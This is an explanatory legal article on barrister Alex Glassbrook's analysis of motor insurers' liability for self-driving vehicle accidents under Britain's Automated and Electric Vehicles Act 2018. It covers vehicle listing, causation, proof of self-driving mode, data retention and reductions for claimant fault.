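# Alex Glassbrook on insurer liability under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018

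## Glassbrook's work and the vehicles the 2018 Act covers

Part 1 of the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 (the 2018 Act) determines who pays first when a self-driving vehicle causes an accident in Great Britain. It makes the vehicle's motor insurer directly liable to people who suffer injury or damage, whether or not anyone drove badly. Alex Glassbrook, a barrister at Temple Garden Chambers in London, wrote about driverless cars before Parliament passed the Act and has followed it since. The Act has been in force for more than five years but does not yet apply to any vehicle on the road.

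Glassbrook joined the Bar in 1995. In *Robots on Wheels*, a 2018 talk published by Temple Garden Chambers, he said his work largely concerned accidents involving machinery, especially road vehicles. He advised both injured people and the drivers who had injured them. He expected autonomous vehicles to reduce casualties, "probably to a very great degree". He also wanted legislation in place before accidents happened, because laws passed afterwards would come too late for the victims.

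His first book, *The Law of Driverless Cars: An Introduction*, came out in 2017. Imperial College London, where he is an honorary senior research fellow in civil and environmental engineering, lists it as the first British book on the topic. He wrote the second edition, published in 2019, with Emma Northey and Scarlett Milligan. His textbook *Advanced, Automated and Electric Vehicle Law* appeared in 2024. In 2019 he also sent a paper to the Law Commissions, the law reform bodies for England and Wales and for Scotland, which jointly reviewed automated vehicle law from 2018 to 2022. He worked with Lucy McCormick and Adam King on a further response in 2021, written on behalf of the Bar Council.

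He publishes shorter pieces on AEVlaw.com, his chambers' blog. His January 2026 article, according to Temple Garden Chambers' *New AEVlaw.com article* (2026), discussed the description of automated vehicles as robots and the passenger trials due that spring. Temple Garden Chambers' *Automated & Electric Vehicles* page lists a February 2025 webinar on the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (the 2024 Act), an April 2025 article on when ministers would bring it into force, and a March 2026 talk at a Motor Insurers' Bureau briefing on vehicle data. He was due to compare British and Japanese legislation at a symposium in Japan in April 2026. In September 2026 he joined Tom Barnes of the insurer Admiral in a videocast on artificial intelligence.

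### The problem of the missing driver

An ordinary road claim in Britain is a claim in negligence. Glassbrook, Northey and Milligan explain in *A Practical Guide to the Law of Driverless Cars* that the claimant must prove that the driver owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable driver, and caused the damage by doing so. The duty is rarely disputed, and most cases depend on what the driver did or failed to do.

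If no driver was negligent, an injured person's claim has no obvious defendant. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills, in *Green light for new Automated and Electric Vehicles Act*, gave the example of an active cruise control that fails so suddenly that the driver has no chance to react. The driver may well show that they were not negligent. The injured person must then bring a product liability claim against the manufacturer and prove a defect in a complicated machine, even if the injury is only a broken wrist. The firm described this as the situation the Act seeks to avoid for highly and fully automated vehicles.

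Under the Act, the insurer pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. The Act received Royal Assent on 19 July 2018. Its liability provisions took effect almost three years later, on 21 April 2021, when the Commencement No. 1 Regulations (2021) brought sections 1 to 8 into force.

### The list and the definition

Coverage depends on two things, the legal status of the vehicle and what it was doing at the time.

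Section 1 of the 2018 Act requires the Secretary of State to keep and publish a list of motor vehicles that meet two conditions. First, the Secretary of State must consider them designed or adapted to be capable of "safely driving themselves" in at least some circumstances. Second, it must be lawful to use them while they drive themselves, in at least some circumstances, on British roads or in other public places. The list may identify vehicles by type, by registration details or "in some other way". Only a listed vehicle is an automated vehicle for the purposes of Part 1, so a car that can drive itself safely with nobody aboard still falls outside the Act if the Secretary of State has not listed it.

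The second question concerns the moment of the accident. Under section 8, a vehicle is driving itself when its mode of operation leaves no individual in control and it "does not need to be monitored" by one either. The important word is "need". A nervous owner who watches the road throughout does not take the car outside the definition, provided the mode does not require the watching. A listed car with a human steering is, for that part of the journey, an ordinary car. (How a claimant proves which mode was running belongs with the insurer's duty to pay.)

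Section 1 refers to vehicles driving themselves, and section 8 defines that phrase, so a car that always needs a human monitor should never be on the list.

### Ford's hands-free system

Glassbrook applied both steps when the Department for Transport approved a Ford system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. In MotorPro's *Big interview*, for the Institute of the Motor Industry, he said he thought the approval did not create the first automated vehicle under the 2018 Act, because the Secretary of State had not listed the vehicle and it did not seem to meet the requirement that the driver need not monitor the system.

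Either reason would be enough. The first is legally decisive, but a ministerial decision could change it. The second concerns the car's design, which Glassbrook summarised as "hands off, eyes on", and explains why a listing would have been hard to justify. He classed the car as one with advanced driver assistance, but called letting go of the wheel a "profound step". He doubted that the Highway Code had caught up, because rule 150 offers only general warnings about assistance systems and rule 160 still tells drivers to keep both hands on the wheel. He also worried about the safety implications of media reports that described the system as driverless.

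An accident in such a car therefore remains an ordinary negligence case. Glassbrook expected that a court might one day have to decide how much attention the law requires of a driver using a hands-off system. The general standard, that of a reasonably prudent driver, has hardly changed since *Nettleship v Weston* in 1971.

### Are Level 3 vehicles covered?

Engineers classify these systems using a scale from SAE International, formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers. Almost everyone who writes about the 2018 Act uses this scale, although the Act itself does not.

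| SAE level | What the system does | What the human must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or momentary help | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Do the rest and supervise |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Supervise constantly |
| 3 | Does all the driving in limited conditions | Take over when the system asks |
| 4 | Does all the driving in limited conditions and deals with its own failures | Nothing while the system is on |
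| 5 | Does all the driving wherever a human could | Nothing |

In his 2018 talk, Glassbrook said mass-produced cars were at Level 2. He added that some manufacturers planned to sell Level 3 cars soon, while others meant to go straight to Level 4 because they found Level 3 less attractive.

The next year, Glassbrook and colleagues wrote that Level 3 vehicles were "highly unlikely" to come under the 2018 Act. They said that a user must constantly monitor such a vehicle, and that the vehicle can prompt the user to take over at any time. Its ability to drive itself safely could therefore never be guaranteed, which appeared to put it outside section 1.

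The premise that a Level 3 user must monitor constantly does not match the SAE definition, which requires constant supervision at Level 2. At Level 3 the system does all the driving while it is engaged, and the user must be ready to take over when asked, which is a different duty from watching the road. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the successor firm, labels Level 3 "eyes off" in *Robotaxis, ADAS and the regulatory framework for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain*, in contrast to Ford's "hands off, eyes on". The same premise underlies the book's unease with a Law Commission proposal to relieve the user of responsibility while the system drives. If the user must monitor at all times, the three authors asked, should the law not scrutinise how well they do it? That question mostly does not arise for a true Level 3 car.

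Their point about handovers is stronger. A car that may call on a distracted human at short notice could be dangerous, and section 1 requires vehicles to drive themselves *safely*. But it requires only the capability to do so in "at least some circumstances or situations", and a car that can drive itself in motorway traffic and hands back control before the exit seems to fit those words comfortably.

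The government has taken that broader reading and applied it to the automated lane keeping system, a Level 3 technology that steers, accelerates and brakes on motorway-type roads without further input from the driver. In April 2021 the Department for Transport said that cars with such systems could count as self-driving if they had type approval and no evidence cast doubt on their ability to drive themselves. The government's response that year included a sample list to show manufacturers what the section 1 entries would look like, with columns for the model, the date of the decision and any restrictions.

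The position was no less strict in May 2026, when the Vehicle Certification Agency updated its page *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*. According to the page, vehicles should meet the threshold and join the list if they have approval under the relevant United Nations regulation and the United Kingdom is among their intended places of operation. The agency still decides case by case. It looks for evidence that the car can obey British traffic rules, that the manufacturer has validated the system in Great Britain, and that there is a way to download the data showing when the system was engaged.

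The 2019 prediction looks wrong about the list, because section 1 makes listing depend on the minister's opinion, and ministers have stated theirs. The prediction may still have some limited relevance under section 8, where an insurer facing a claim over a listed Level 3 car could argue that being ready to take over amounts to a need to monitor. The argument looks weak, because being ready is different from watching, but no court has ruled on it.

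### The position in late 2026

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 will remove most of that argument by changing how vehicles qualify. In place of the list, the Secretary of State will authorise vehicles that satisfy a "self-driving test", which requires a feature that allows the vehicle to travel autonomously, safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously when equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately. Each authorisation takes effect on entry in a public register. It must specify how the feature is engaged, where it may be used, and whether it works with a "user-in-charge", a person who may have to take over. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer treats features with a user-in-charge as akin to Level 3. The vehicle must keep driving safely while it waits for that person to respond, and must cope if they do not.

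Schedule 2 then amends the 2018 Act to match, but keeps the insurer's liability to victims. It deletes section 1 and redefines "driving itself" to mean travelling while an authorised automation feature is engaged. A court would no longer have to ask whether the feature needed monitoring, because the minister would have dealt with that when authorising it.

Almost none of this is in force yet. The authorisation provisions await a commencement date, and ministers cannot use them until both Houses of Parliament approve a statement of safety principles. Consultation on a draft statement ran until 9 September 2026, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons in *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). In *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), the Department for Transport gives late 2027 as the date for the remaining provisions. The main part already in force is Part 5, which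 covers permits for automated passenger services and mostly took effect on 15 May 2026. From 7 January 2027, marketing rules will reserve words such as "driverless" and "self-driving" for listed or authorised vehicles. This partly addresses Glassbrook's worry about the Ford system, though the rules bind marketers and not journalists.

So a vehicle can still come under the 2018 Act only by being listed, and the government's page *Self-driving vehicles listed for use in Great Britain* (2022) still showed no vehicles in May 2026. No vehicle can be authorised either, because the power to authorise vehicles is not yet in force. In October the London Assembly Transport Committee, in *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), said that fully autonomous passenger services had yet to launch anywhere in Europe.

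Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September 2026, in robotaxis that still have a driver. At that date no operator in London had completed even the first stage of the permit process for running without one. As Popa explained in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (2026), the cars run under private hire licences, and the licensed driver must stay ready to intervene and is legally responsible throughout. The cars are not on the list and a human has to monitor them, so Glassbrook's two reasons about Ford apply almost unchanged.

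The driverless pilots will fall under the 2018 Act. The Department for Transport's guidance excludes any vehicle that needs a safety driver, and a successful application leads to a section 1 listing, an exemption from certain vehicle regulations and, where passengers are involved, a permit. The operator must hold a motor policy that covers at least third-party liability and the insurer's liability under section 2. HCR Law, in *Introduction of driverless vehicles* (2026), warned in July that insurers faced uncertainty over claims from trial vehicles before the 2024 Act is fully in force, and complained that insurers had no guidance specific to insurance. That concern seems overstated for the pilots, because the listing and the policy requirement together make section 2 apply. It is fairer for trials with a safety driver, since those claims still depend on ordinary negligence and on what the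 driver should have done.

No court has decided a claim under section 2. No vehicle is on the list, so no accident can yet have met that section's first condition. Section 7 requires a ministerial report on how well Part 1 is working, but it is not due until two years after the list is first published.

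## When section 2 makes the insurer pay

Once a vehicle is on the list, a claim against its insurer depends on section 2(1) of the 2018 Act. The claimant must show that an automated vehicle caused an accident while driving itself on a road or other public place in Great Britain, that the vehicle was insured at the time, and that the claimant suffered damage as a result. If so, "the insurer is liable for that damage". The subsection does not mention negligence or defects.

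Phillip Morgan, who teaches law at the University of York, questions the scope of two of these elements in *Tort and Autonomous Vehicle Accidents*. He doubts that a car that has parked itself in a dangerous place is still "driving itself" when someone runs into it, because section 8 requires the vehicle to be operating. He has a similar doubt about a car standing in traffic with its engine off. He is also unsure whether "accident" covers a deliberate collision, such as one caused by a hacker who has taken over the car. If courts read the word as they do for conventional vehicles, the hacker's victim may have a claim.

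### Who can claim, and for what

Section 2 protects "an insured person or any other person". Pedestrians, cyclists, passengers and people in other vehicles can all claim, but the real novelty is the protection for the vehicle's own user. Compulsory motor insurance normally covers a driver's liability to other people and not the driver's own injuries, as the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission explained in their preliminary consultation paper of 2018. A driver who hits a tree and breaks a leg usually has nobody to sue. If a listed car hits the same tree while driving itself, the person in the driving seat can claim against the car's insurer. (Sections 3 and 4 remove some of this protection from users who switch the system on at the wrong time or interfere with the software.)

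"Damage" means death, personal injury and most damage to property. If a driverless delivery van knocks down a garden wall, the wall's owner can claim, but the van's owner cannot use section 2 to recover the cost of the van. The section also excludes parcels that the van was carrying for payment and property in the custody or control of the insured person, such as a laptop on the seat beside them. Morgan puts the limit on property claims from any one accident at £1.2 million. Section 2 sets no limit for death or injury.

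Morgan argues that Parliament has, apparently without noticing, put these victims in a better position than people hit by human drivers. They do not have to prove fault, and they may also have wider rights to claim for psychiatric harm. In negligence, a bystander who suffers purely psychiatric harm from witnessing an accident normally needs a close tie of love and affection with someone involved in it. Section 2 has no such condition, so a stranger who saw the crash might be able to claim. But a claimant under the Act has only three years to sue for property damage, whereas the ordinary limit in England and Wales is six.

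Section 2(2) makes the vehicle's owner liable instead of an insurer, but only where the vehicle is uninsured and the law exempts it from compulsory insurance, either because it belongs to one of certain public bodies or because it is in the public service of the Crown. Morgan describes the owner as liable whenever an automated vehicle has no insurance. That is too broad, because neither section 2(1) nor section 2(2) covers a private owner who lets a policy lapse.

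Section 2(7) preserves everyone else's liability. An injured cyclist can still sue the negligent driver of another vehicle, or the manufacturer of a defective one. Few claimants will do so if an insurer has to pay them without proof of fault, but the insurer's own recovery claim depends on those liabilities.

### "Caused by"

The phrase "caused by" has produced the most argument. Section 8(3) extends it to an accident "partly caused" by an automated vehicle and otherwise leaves its meaning to the courts.

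Courts usually start by asking whether the accident would have happened but for the alleged cause. That test alone would include far too many consequences, so courts also exclude those that are remote or where a later event intervened. The Law Commissions described this as a broad, common-sense approach in which judges consider the purpose of the particular law. Morgan also expects a "but for" test. He points out that "caused by" is narrower than the wording of the compulsory insurance rules, which extend to liability "arising out of" the use of a vehicle.

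The Law Commissions tested the wording of section 2 with two examples. In the first, the mere sight of an automated vehicle startles a cyclist, who swerves into a pedestrian. The Law Commissions did not think section 2 would apply. In the second, the cyclist loses control because the vehicle is changing lanes erratically. A court may well find that the vehicle partly caused that accident, even though it touched nobody. The two cases differ in how well the vehicle drove, and the Law Commissions accepted that causation could not be completely separated from fault.

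In Glassbrook's most useful example, an automated vehicle swerves to avoid an erratic cyclist and hits a parked car. The question is whether the automated vehicle's insurer has to pay the parked car's owner.

On a strict reading, the court asks only whether the vehicle was a cause of the damage. The vehicle was a cause, because the parked car would be unharmed without the swerve. The cyclist was a cause too, but under section 8 a partial cause is enough. The insurer therefore pays, even if the swerve was sensible. It can then try to recover the money from the cyclist, but if the cyclist is uninsured and has no money, the insurer bears the loss.

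On a fault-based reading, the court compares the automated vehicle with a human driver. A driver who swerves to save a cyclist's life and hits a parked car has probably not been negligent, since courts rarely hold drivers liable for a split-second choice between bad options, so the parked car's owner would have no claim against them. If the same standard applies to the automated vehicle, the court treats the cyclist as the only legal cause. The owner then recovers nothing under section 2 and must pursue the cyclist or claim on their own policy.

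The Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders, the industry's trade body, reasonably asked why the law should treat a necessary swerve by an automated system differently from the same swerve by a driver. Morgan similarly complains that strict liability for automated vehicles alone discourages their use even where they are no more dangerous than human drivers. These are mainly objections to the policy, and the strict reading of the Act still seems better. Section 2 has no fault requirement, section 8 makes a partial cause sufficient, and the owner of the parked car did nothing to contribute to the damage beyond parking there. The Law Commissions expected courts to be "less concerned with fault" and more concerned with compensating victims, though they declined to predict the outcome of any case.

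The strict reading is harder to accept when the automated vehicle does nothing. Suppose a human driver runs into the back of it and pushes it into the car in front. The Law Commissions thought that the automated vehicle's insurer might have to pay for the car in front and then recover the money from the human driver's insurer. Alternatively, a court might decide that the automated vehicle was not a cause. Section 8(3) gives this some support because it treats causally related accidents as one accident, so the court could say that the human driver caused all of it. The answer matters most when the human driver is uninsured. The Motor Insurers' Bureau, the industry-funded body that compensates victims of uninsured drivers, typically does not pay if another insurer is liable, so the automated vehicle's insurer would bear the cost.

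### Glassbrook's case for leaving causation to the courts

The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission asked whether causation needed guidance or could be left to judges. *Automated Vehicles* (2019), their analysis of the responses, counted 80 respondents on the point, of whom 39 wanted guidance, 33 preferred to leave it to the courts and eight had no firm view. Twelve of the 13 insurers wanted guidance. Lawyers were more evenly divided, with nine for the courts and seven for guidance.

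According to Temple Garden Chambers' *Driverless Law* (2019), Glassbrook's paper discusses how the 2018 Act deals with causation, contribution and contributory negligence, and how courts might view those issues. In the passages that the Law Commissions quoted, he favoured leaving causation to judges for two reasons. The first was that causation is a legal issue, and a complex one where there is "scientific uncertainty as to causative mechanisms", which he thought likely with automated vehicles. The second was that causation depends heavily on the facts, and a judge can decide a particular case on "ascertainable past facts", whereas someone writing general guidance has to predict.

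He said that academics and practitioners should take every opportunity to debate and teach the problem in the meantime. But he thought it more hazardous to pretend to certainty before anyone knew the facts. He also saw little benefit in "multiplying complex arguments as to the reasonableness of non-human decisions". That remark counts against a fault-based test, under which the main issue would be whether the swerve was reasonable, though it does not settle the parked car example.

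The Association of British Insurers, responding jointly with the motor research centre Thatcham Research, was worried that insurers "may be less able to price accurately" the risk if nobody knows which accidents section 2 covers. The Forum of Insurance Lawyers doubted that judges could rely on common sense when nobody yet knew what it required of the new technology. The insurer NFU Mutual expected reliance on the courts to raise costs and delay settlements, particularly for small claims.

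These respondents did not all want the same guidance. Direct Line wanted confirmation of its understanding that the Act was not meant to create strict liability and that "the usual rules surrounding 'fault' would apply". Stewarts Law, a firm that represents claimants, wanted Parliament to redraft section 2 to provide "true strict liability". It feared that insurers would refuse to pay on the ground that the vehicle could not have avoided the accident, and that victims would struggle to prove causation, as many have in product liability claims. The firm oddly traced the problem to the words "partly caused by", which widen the insurer's liability, when the room for argument comes from the word "caused".

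Guidance could not have satisfied both Direct Line and Stewarts, and it would not have ended the dispute, because only Parliament or a court can determine what section 2 means. This supports Glassbrook's view that case law would have to settle the question. DAC Beachcroft, a law firm that does insurance work, agreed with him because nobody could write an exhaustive list of scenarios.

NFU Mutual's objection is harder to answer. Most motor claims are small, and a claim for a dented parked car may never be worth appealing. A county court's decision on it would not bind other courts, so insurers could pay or dispute such claims for years before a higher court set a rule. They could shorten the wait by funding a test case, though guidance might have saved them that cost if everyone had been willing to follow it.

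The Law Commissions concluded in 2019 that reforming the law on causation was not a priority. In their third consultation, they provisionally proposed that the Act's approach was "adequate at this stage". IFoA (2021), the response from the actuaries' professional body, quotes this wording.

### Proving that the car was driving itself

Which mode the car was in is a question of fact, unlike causation, which is partly a legal judgment. But the victim may have no way of knowing the answer. A pedestrian hit by the car is unlikely to have noticed whether the person in the driving seat was steering, or to know that the car could drive itself at all.

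The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (APIL) made this objection in a briefing for MPs, *Automated Vehicles Bill* (2024). Claimants carry the burden of proof, and the 2018 Act does not change that. APIL warned that an insurer with a financial reason not to pay could deny that the car was driving itself, or refuse to say. The victim would then have to prove that a human driver was negligent, which might be impossible if the car had in fact been driving itself.

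Parliament had several chances to address this while debating what became the 2024 Act. In the House of Lords, Lord Liddle proposed removing the words "driving itself" from the test. The transport minister, Lord Davies of Gower, replied in January 2024 that a victim could claim from the relevant insurer whether a driver was at fault or the vehicle was in self-driving mode, and that the insurer could then work out which part of its cover applied. Lord Liddle withdrew the amendment. According to Lucie Clinch of Stewarts, he did so on the understanding that claimants would not have to prove that the vehicle was driving itself, but she found it unclear how this would work in practice.

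The minister's answer is right for most accidents. Morgan explains that a single policy must cover both the vehicle and its driver, so the same insurer is responsible whether the car or the driver was in control. A claimant can therefore argue that the insurer is liable under section 2 if the car was driving itself, and that the driver was negligent if it was not. Where a car has gone through a red light, one of these arguments should succeed.

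The answer fails where no driver would have been negligent. The owner of the parked car, for example, may win only by showing that the vehicle was driving itself. The answer also fails when the injured person was in the driving seat, because that person can claim from the insurer only if the car was driving itself. Morgan thinks handovers will be especially difficult, since a few seconds could determine whether the claim succeeds. Lord Liddle asked who is in charge between the car's request for the human to take over and the moment they do, but Clinch reports that the question went unanswered.

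Lord Berkeley proposed a different solution in his Amendment 34. If someone outside an authorised automated vehicle suffered damage in an accident involving it, courts would have had to assume that the vehicle caused the accident "unless proved otherwise". The law firm Browne Jacobson reported that he did not move the amendment at the report stage on 6 February 2024. Supporters had pointed to the imbalance between a pedestrian and a company whose vehicle carries half a dozen cameras. The firm found one counter-argument compelling, that the presumption might give the impression that other road users had less of a duty to take care. It also said the presumption would apply whether or not the self-driving feature was active, but the amendment's wording is less clear on this, because it dealt with causation and did not remove the separate requirement that the vehicle be driving itself.

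In the Commons that March, APIL supported NC5, a new clause from the Labour MP Bill Esterson, which would have relieved claimants of proving that the vehicle was driving itself. A solicitor would only have had to check that it was an authorised automated vehicle. The Bill became law in May 2024 with the requirement still in place. APIL said it remained disappointed in *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2026), its response to a government call for evidence.

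### Keeping and sharing vehicle data

Glassbrook's argument for the courts depends on whether they can find out what happened. When nobody was driving, much of the evidence will be in the vehicle's records, and Morgan notes that the 2018 Act does not require anyone to create or keep them.

Keeping all of a vehicle's data is hardly practical. The Law Commissions heard that a vehicle under test could generate several terabytes a day. The Association of British Insurers proposed a short record covering at least 30 seconds before an incident and 15 seconds after it. The record would be stored for at least six months and would include the time, the location, the automated mode in use and any intervention by the driver. This should work well if the vehicle detects a collision. It may not work if a cyclist swerves out of the vehicle's way and falls without touching it, because nothing triggers the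 system to save the record.

One possible remedy was to make victims report accidents quickly. DAC Beachcroft suggested 24 hours in most cases, partly to deter false claims once the data had gone. APIL replied that some victims would be too badly hurt to report anything, and others would not yet realise how serious their injuries were. Even Direct Line thought a deadline short enough to match normal data storage could be "extremely punitive". The Bar Council suggested a period such as six months to tell the police, but did not want a missed deadline to bar an injury claim. This was a sensible compromise, though it would not have helped much if the vehicle had overwritten its data within days.

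The emphasis has since moved to the companies that hold the data. The law firm Keoghs' *Autonomous Vehicles Policy* explains that the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping requires an on-board black box recorder, and that the firm expected the data to be kept for at least three years and four months. The Department for Transport's call for evidence, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, opened in December 2025 and, according to Clyde & Co's *Automated vehicles* (2025), ran until 5 March 2026. APIL's response to it discusses a proposed retention period of 39 months and a duty to disclose data to insurers.

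Most injury claimants have three years to sue, so keeping data for 39 months leaves a margin of three months. But 39 months is far too short for children, whose three years begin at 18 in England and Wales. Someone injured at eight could sue at 20, roughly nine years after the data had gone. APIL wants companies to preserve data about any collision until the legal proceedings are over.

APIL also wants injured people and their lawyers to have the same right to the data as insurers. If the holder does not disclose the data, APIL argues, the law should treat the vehicle as if it had been driving itself. This is narrower and more practical than removing the requirement, because it would apply only when the evidence was missing. But the manufacturer may hold the data while the insurer pays the claim, so the rule could penalise an insurer for a refusal it could not prevent, unless the insurer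 also had an enforceable right to the data.

Regulations under the 2024 Act will set the detailed rules. In *Shaping the future of automated vehicles*, Slaughter and May said it expected further consultation in 2026 on retention and disclosure. In November Peter Allchorne, who works for a DAC Beachcroft business, advised insurers in *What data will insurers need to handle automated vehicle claims?* (2026) to request only core data sets where possible.

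A core data set should usually show whether the car was driving itself, but it may not show why the car swerved. In its response to the Law Commissions, the Forum of Insurance Lawyers warned that sensor data, images and possibly camera footage might be needed for incidents without a collision. A court would probably need the same material to decide whether an automated vehicle frightened a cyclist into hitting a pedestrian.

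## How section 3 reduces damages for the claimant's own fault

When an insurer is liable under section 2, section 3(1) of the 2018 Act reduces the damages if the injured person helped to cause the accident or made their own injuries worse. The reduction follows the Law Reform (Contributory Negligence) Act 1945 (the 1945 Act), which courts already apply to careless drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. Only the claimant's own fault counts, so if an automated vehicle swerves around an erratic cyclist into a parked car, the cyclist's conduct does not reduce the damages owed to the parked car's owner.

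The 1945 Act does not fit these claims neatly. It applies where damage results partly from the claimant's fault and partly from someone else's, and the court then reduces the damages by whatever amount is "just and equitable" given the claimant's share of responsibility. But an insurer that pays under section 2 has done nothing wrong, so the court has no second fault to compare with the claimant's.

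Parliament dealt with this by having the court pretend two things. Under section 3(1), the court asks what reduction would apply if the claimant were suing "a person other than the insurer or vehicle owner". Under section 6(3), it treats the vehicle's behaviour as the fault of whoever is liable under section 2, normally the insurer. The Law Commissions called these situations counter-factual and said their combined effect could be difficult to follow. Part of the difficulty is that section 3(1) replaces the insurer with another defendant, while section 6(3) treats the insurer as at fault. The only sensible way to combine them is to imagine a defendant who is responsible for what the vehicle did, and to compare the claimant's fault with that person's.

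Section 6(3) also covers fatal accidents, so a family's damages fall if the person who died was partly to blame.

### The unlit cyclist

In a hypothetical case, an automated vehicle hits someone cycling at night without lights, whose damages would be £200,000 before any reduction. The court finds the cyclist 25% responsible and deducts £50,000, so the insurer pays £150,000.

The hard part is arriving at the 25%. Nicholas Bevan (2019), in *Answer to Q 17 on the need for a further review*, pointed to *Eagle v Chambers* and the Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Jackson v Murray*, under which courts weigh how much each side's conduct contributed to the damage and how blameworthy each side was. Courts have consistently placed a heavy burden on drivers because cars are dangerous, and that reasoning applies easily to a driverless car, which is just as heavy. Bevan compared a driverless car to a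 "heavy guided missile" and thought the manufacturer's share should reflect the hazard it had put on the road. Blame is harder to assess because a machine cannot be careless, so the court has to imagine a defendant who was.

If a court imagines a human driver in place of the automated vehicle, it will hold the cyclist responsible for much of the accident, because a human would have struggled to see a cyclist without lights. But the vehicle may have lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light and works in the dark, in which case the missing lights might have made very little difference. The Law Commissions, who devised the example but not its figures, feared that section 3(1) would lead courts to apply human standards to a quite different kind of claim.

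The law firm Allen & Overy replied that the 2018 Act did not necessarily require a human standard. According to the Law Commissions' 2019 analysis, the firm suggested comparing the vehicle with a reasonably competent driver who had the same information. Suppose the lidar had detected the cyclist 100 metres away. A driver who knew the cyclist was there and still hit them would have been very careless, and the court might reduce the damages by only 10%. The cyclist would then receive £180,000, £30,000 more than before.

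This test works well when the vehicle can detect more than a person could, but poorly when it detects less. If the sensors miss a pedestrian whom any driver would have noticed, a hypothetical driver with only the sensors' information is hardly to blame, so the pedestrian receives less in damages because the vehicle was badly equipped. A court could avoid this by asking what the vehicle ought to have detected, but the parties would then need expert evidence about sensor design.

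A closer reading of section 3(1) removes some of the difficulty. The reduction applies only if the claimant caused the accident or the damage to some extent, and the court decides this on the actual facts before it considers any hypothetical person. If this vehicle would have detected the cyclist equally well with or without lights, the lack of lights caused neither the accident nor the damage, so there is no reduction, whatever a human driver would have seen. The insurer would have to show that lights would have helped, perhaps because the vehicle also relied on cameras.

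Better sensors might also create new kinds of claimant fault. The charity Sustrans told the Law Commissions that automated vehicles must not make it necessary for pedestrians and cyclists to wear high-visibility clothing or carry a detectable smartphone. Section 3(1) would not prevent an insurer from arguing that a pedestrian without such a device was partly to blame, though the argument would be weak unless most people carried one.

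### Losing the whole claim

Section 3(2) removes the insurer's liability under section 2 altogether, but only to the person in charge of the vehicle, and only if the accident was "wholly due" to that person's negligence in letting the vehicle begin driving itself when that was not appropriate.

Suppose someone ignores a warning and switches on the automated system on an icy motorway. The car slides onto the hard shoulder and injures a breakdown mechanic. If nothing else caused the accident, the person who switched on the system recovers nothing from the insurer under section 2. The mechanic and any injured passenger still get full compensation, because section 3(2) affects only what the insurer owes the person in charge.

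The insurer might try to avoid liability to the mechanic too, by arguing that a system in use outside its limits needs a human monitor and so is not "driving itself" under section 8. The wording of section 3(2) makes that argument difficult, because it implies that a vehicle can begin driving itself when it should not.

Section 3(2) bars a claim only if the accident was wholly due to the person's negligence in letting the vehicle begin driving itself. If the system braked later than it could have, or should not have switched on at all, the accident was not wholly due to that negligence, and the court can only reduce the damages under section 3(1). Someone who was 95% to blame might therefore recover a little. A person who switches the system on properly and then sleeps through the alert to take over might face a large reduction, but section 3(2) does not bar the claim.

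It is less clear whether any other claimant can lose all their damages. Courts reduced damages by 100% in two 1980s cases, *McMullen v NCB* and *Jayes v IMI (Kynoch)*. Both concerned breaches of statutory duty, which the Law Commissions thought similar to liability under section 2. Later decisions criticised the practice, and a leading Scottish textbook rejects it because someone who is solely responsible does not "share" responsibility. Allen & Overy also thought a 100% reduction wrong in principle, because if another road user was entirely responsible, the automated vehicle did not cause the accident and the insurer was never liable.

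That answer does not work if section 2 is read strictly, because the insurer may then be liable even when a pedestrian runs out too late for any vehicle to stop. The insurer would have to rely on section 3(1), and the pedestrian has a reasonable case for keeping some damages. Section 6(3) treats the vehicle's behaviour as fault even if the vehicle did not drive badly, so the pedestrian's fault is never the only one. Section 3(2) would also have been largely unnecessary if section 3(1) could already reduce a claim to nothing. A court might still award the pedestrian very little.

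### Glassbrook and the critics

Of the 79 respondents who addressed the clarity of sections 3(1) and 6(3) in the first consultation, 31 said the sections were not clear enough, 29 said they were, and 19 gave another answer. Even the supporters had reservations about the drafting. The Motor Accident Solicitors Society called it "quite convoluted", and the Association of British Insurers and Thatcham Research conceded that it "may not be ideal", but they thought the intention was clear and expected the provisions to work. The insurer Aviva said the law could put the point much more simply.

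Glassbrook thought the sections worked, although they "require deep exploration". He agreed with the Law Commissions that they were counter-factual, but he was not convinced that this was a criticism, because much about the developing technology was still unknown.

The example of the unlit cyclist supports Glassbrook's view. Because section 3 uses an imagined defendant, the court can choose the right comparison once it knows how the vehicle worked. If Parliament had set a competent human driver as the standard in 2018, it would have decided the cyclist's case in advance, probably wrongly.

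Several critics had different objections. The Senators of the College of Justice, Scotland's senior judges, wanted "a new bespoke provision" rather than to "shoehorn" a very new situation into the 1945 Act. The Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders proposed deleting the phrase about a claim against someone other than the insurer or owner, because it confused the question of who the defendant was. The deletion would have improved the section, because section 6(3) already supplies the fault that the 1945 Act requires, and the court would have had only one thing to imagine. But it would have left open whether the court should judge the vehicle by a driver's eyesight or by its own sensors.

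The Bar Council also said in 2019 that the sections needed guidance or clarification, and treated the two counter-factual situations as evidence of potential uncertainty. It preferred to combine any review with reform of the 1945 Act. The Law Commission's *Responses to the Automated Vehicles consultation 2018-19* shows that Glassbrook had responded separately. He and the Bar Council, his professional body, disagreed on this point.

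### The case for waiting

More broadly, Glassbrook thought the 2018 Act goes "as far as it should and no further". As with causation, he was concerned about false certainty before the facts are known. He thought waiting better served the Act's core purpose of securing compensation for people injured by insured automated vehicles. The Forum of Insurance Lawyers similarly warned that amendments made before anyone fully understood the technology might be out of date by the time they mattered.

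But section 3(1) invites arguments about whether a machine's decisions were reasonable, which Glassbrook wanted to avoid. A court can hardly divide responsibility between a vehicle and a cyclist without deciding how well the vehicle drove, though it can hold an insurer liable under section 2 without deciding this. The 2018 Act therefore postpones much of the argument about fault until the court works out how much the insurer must pay.

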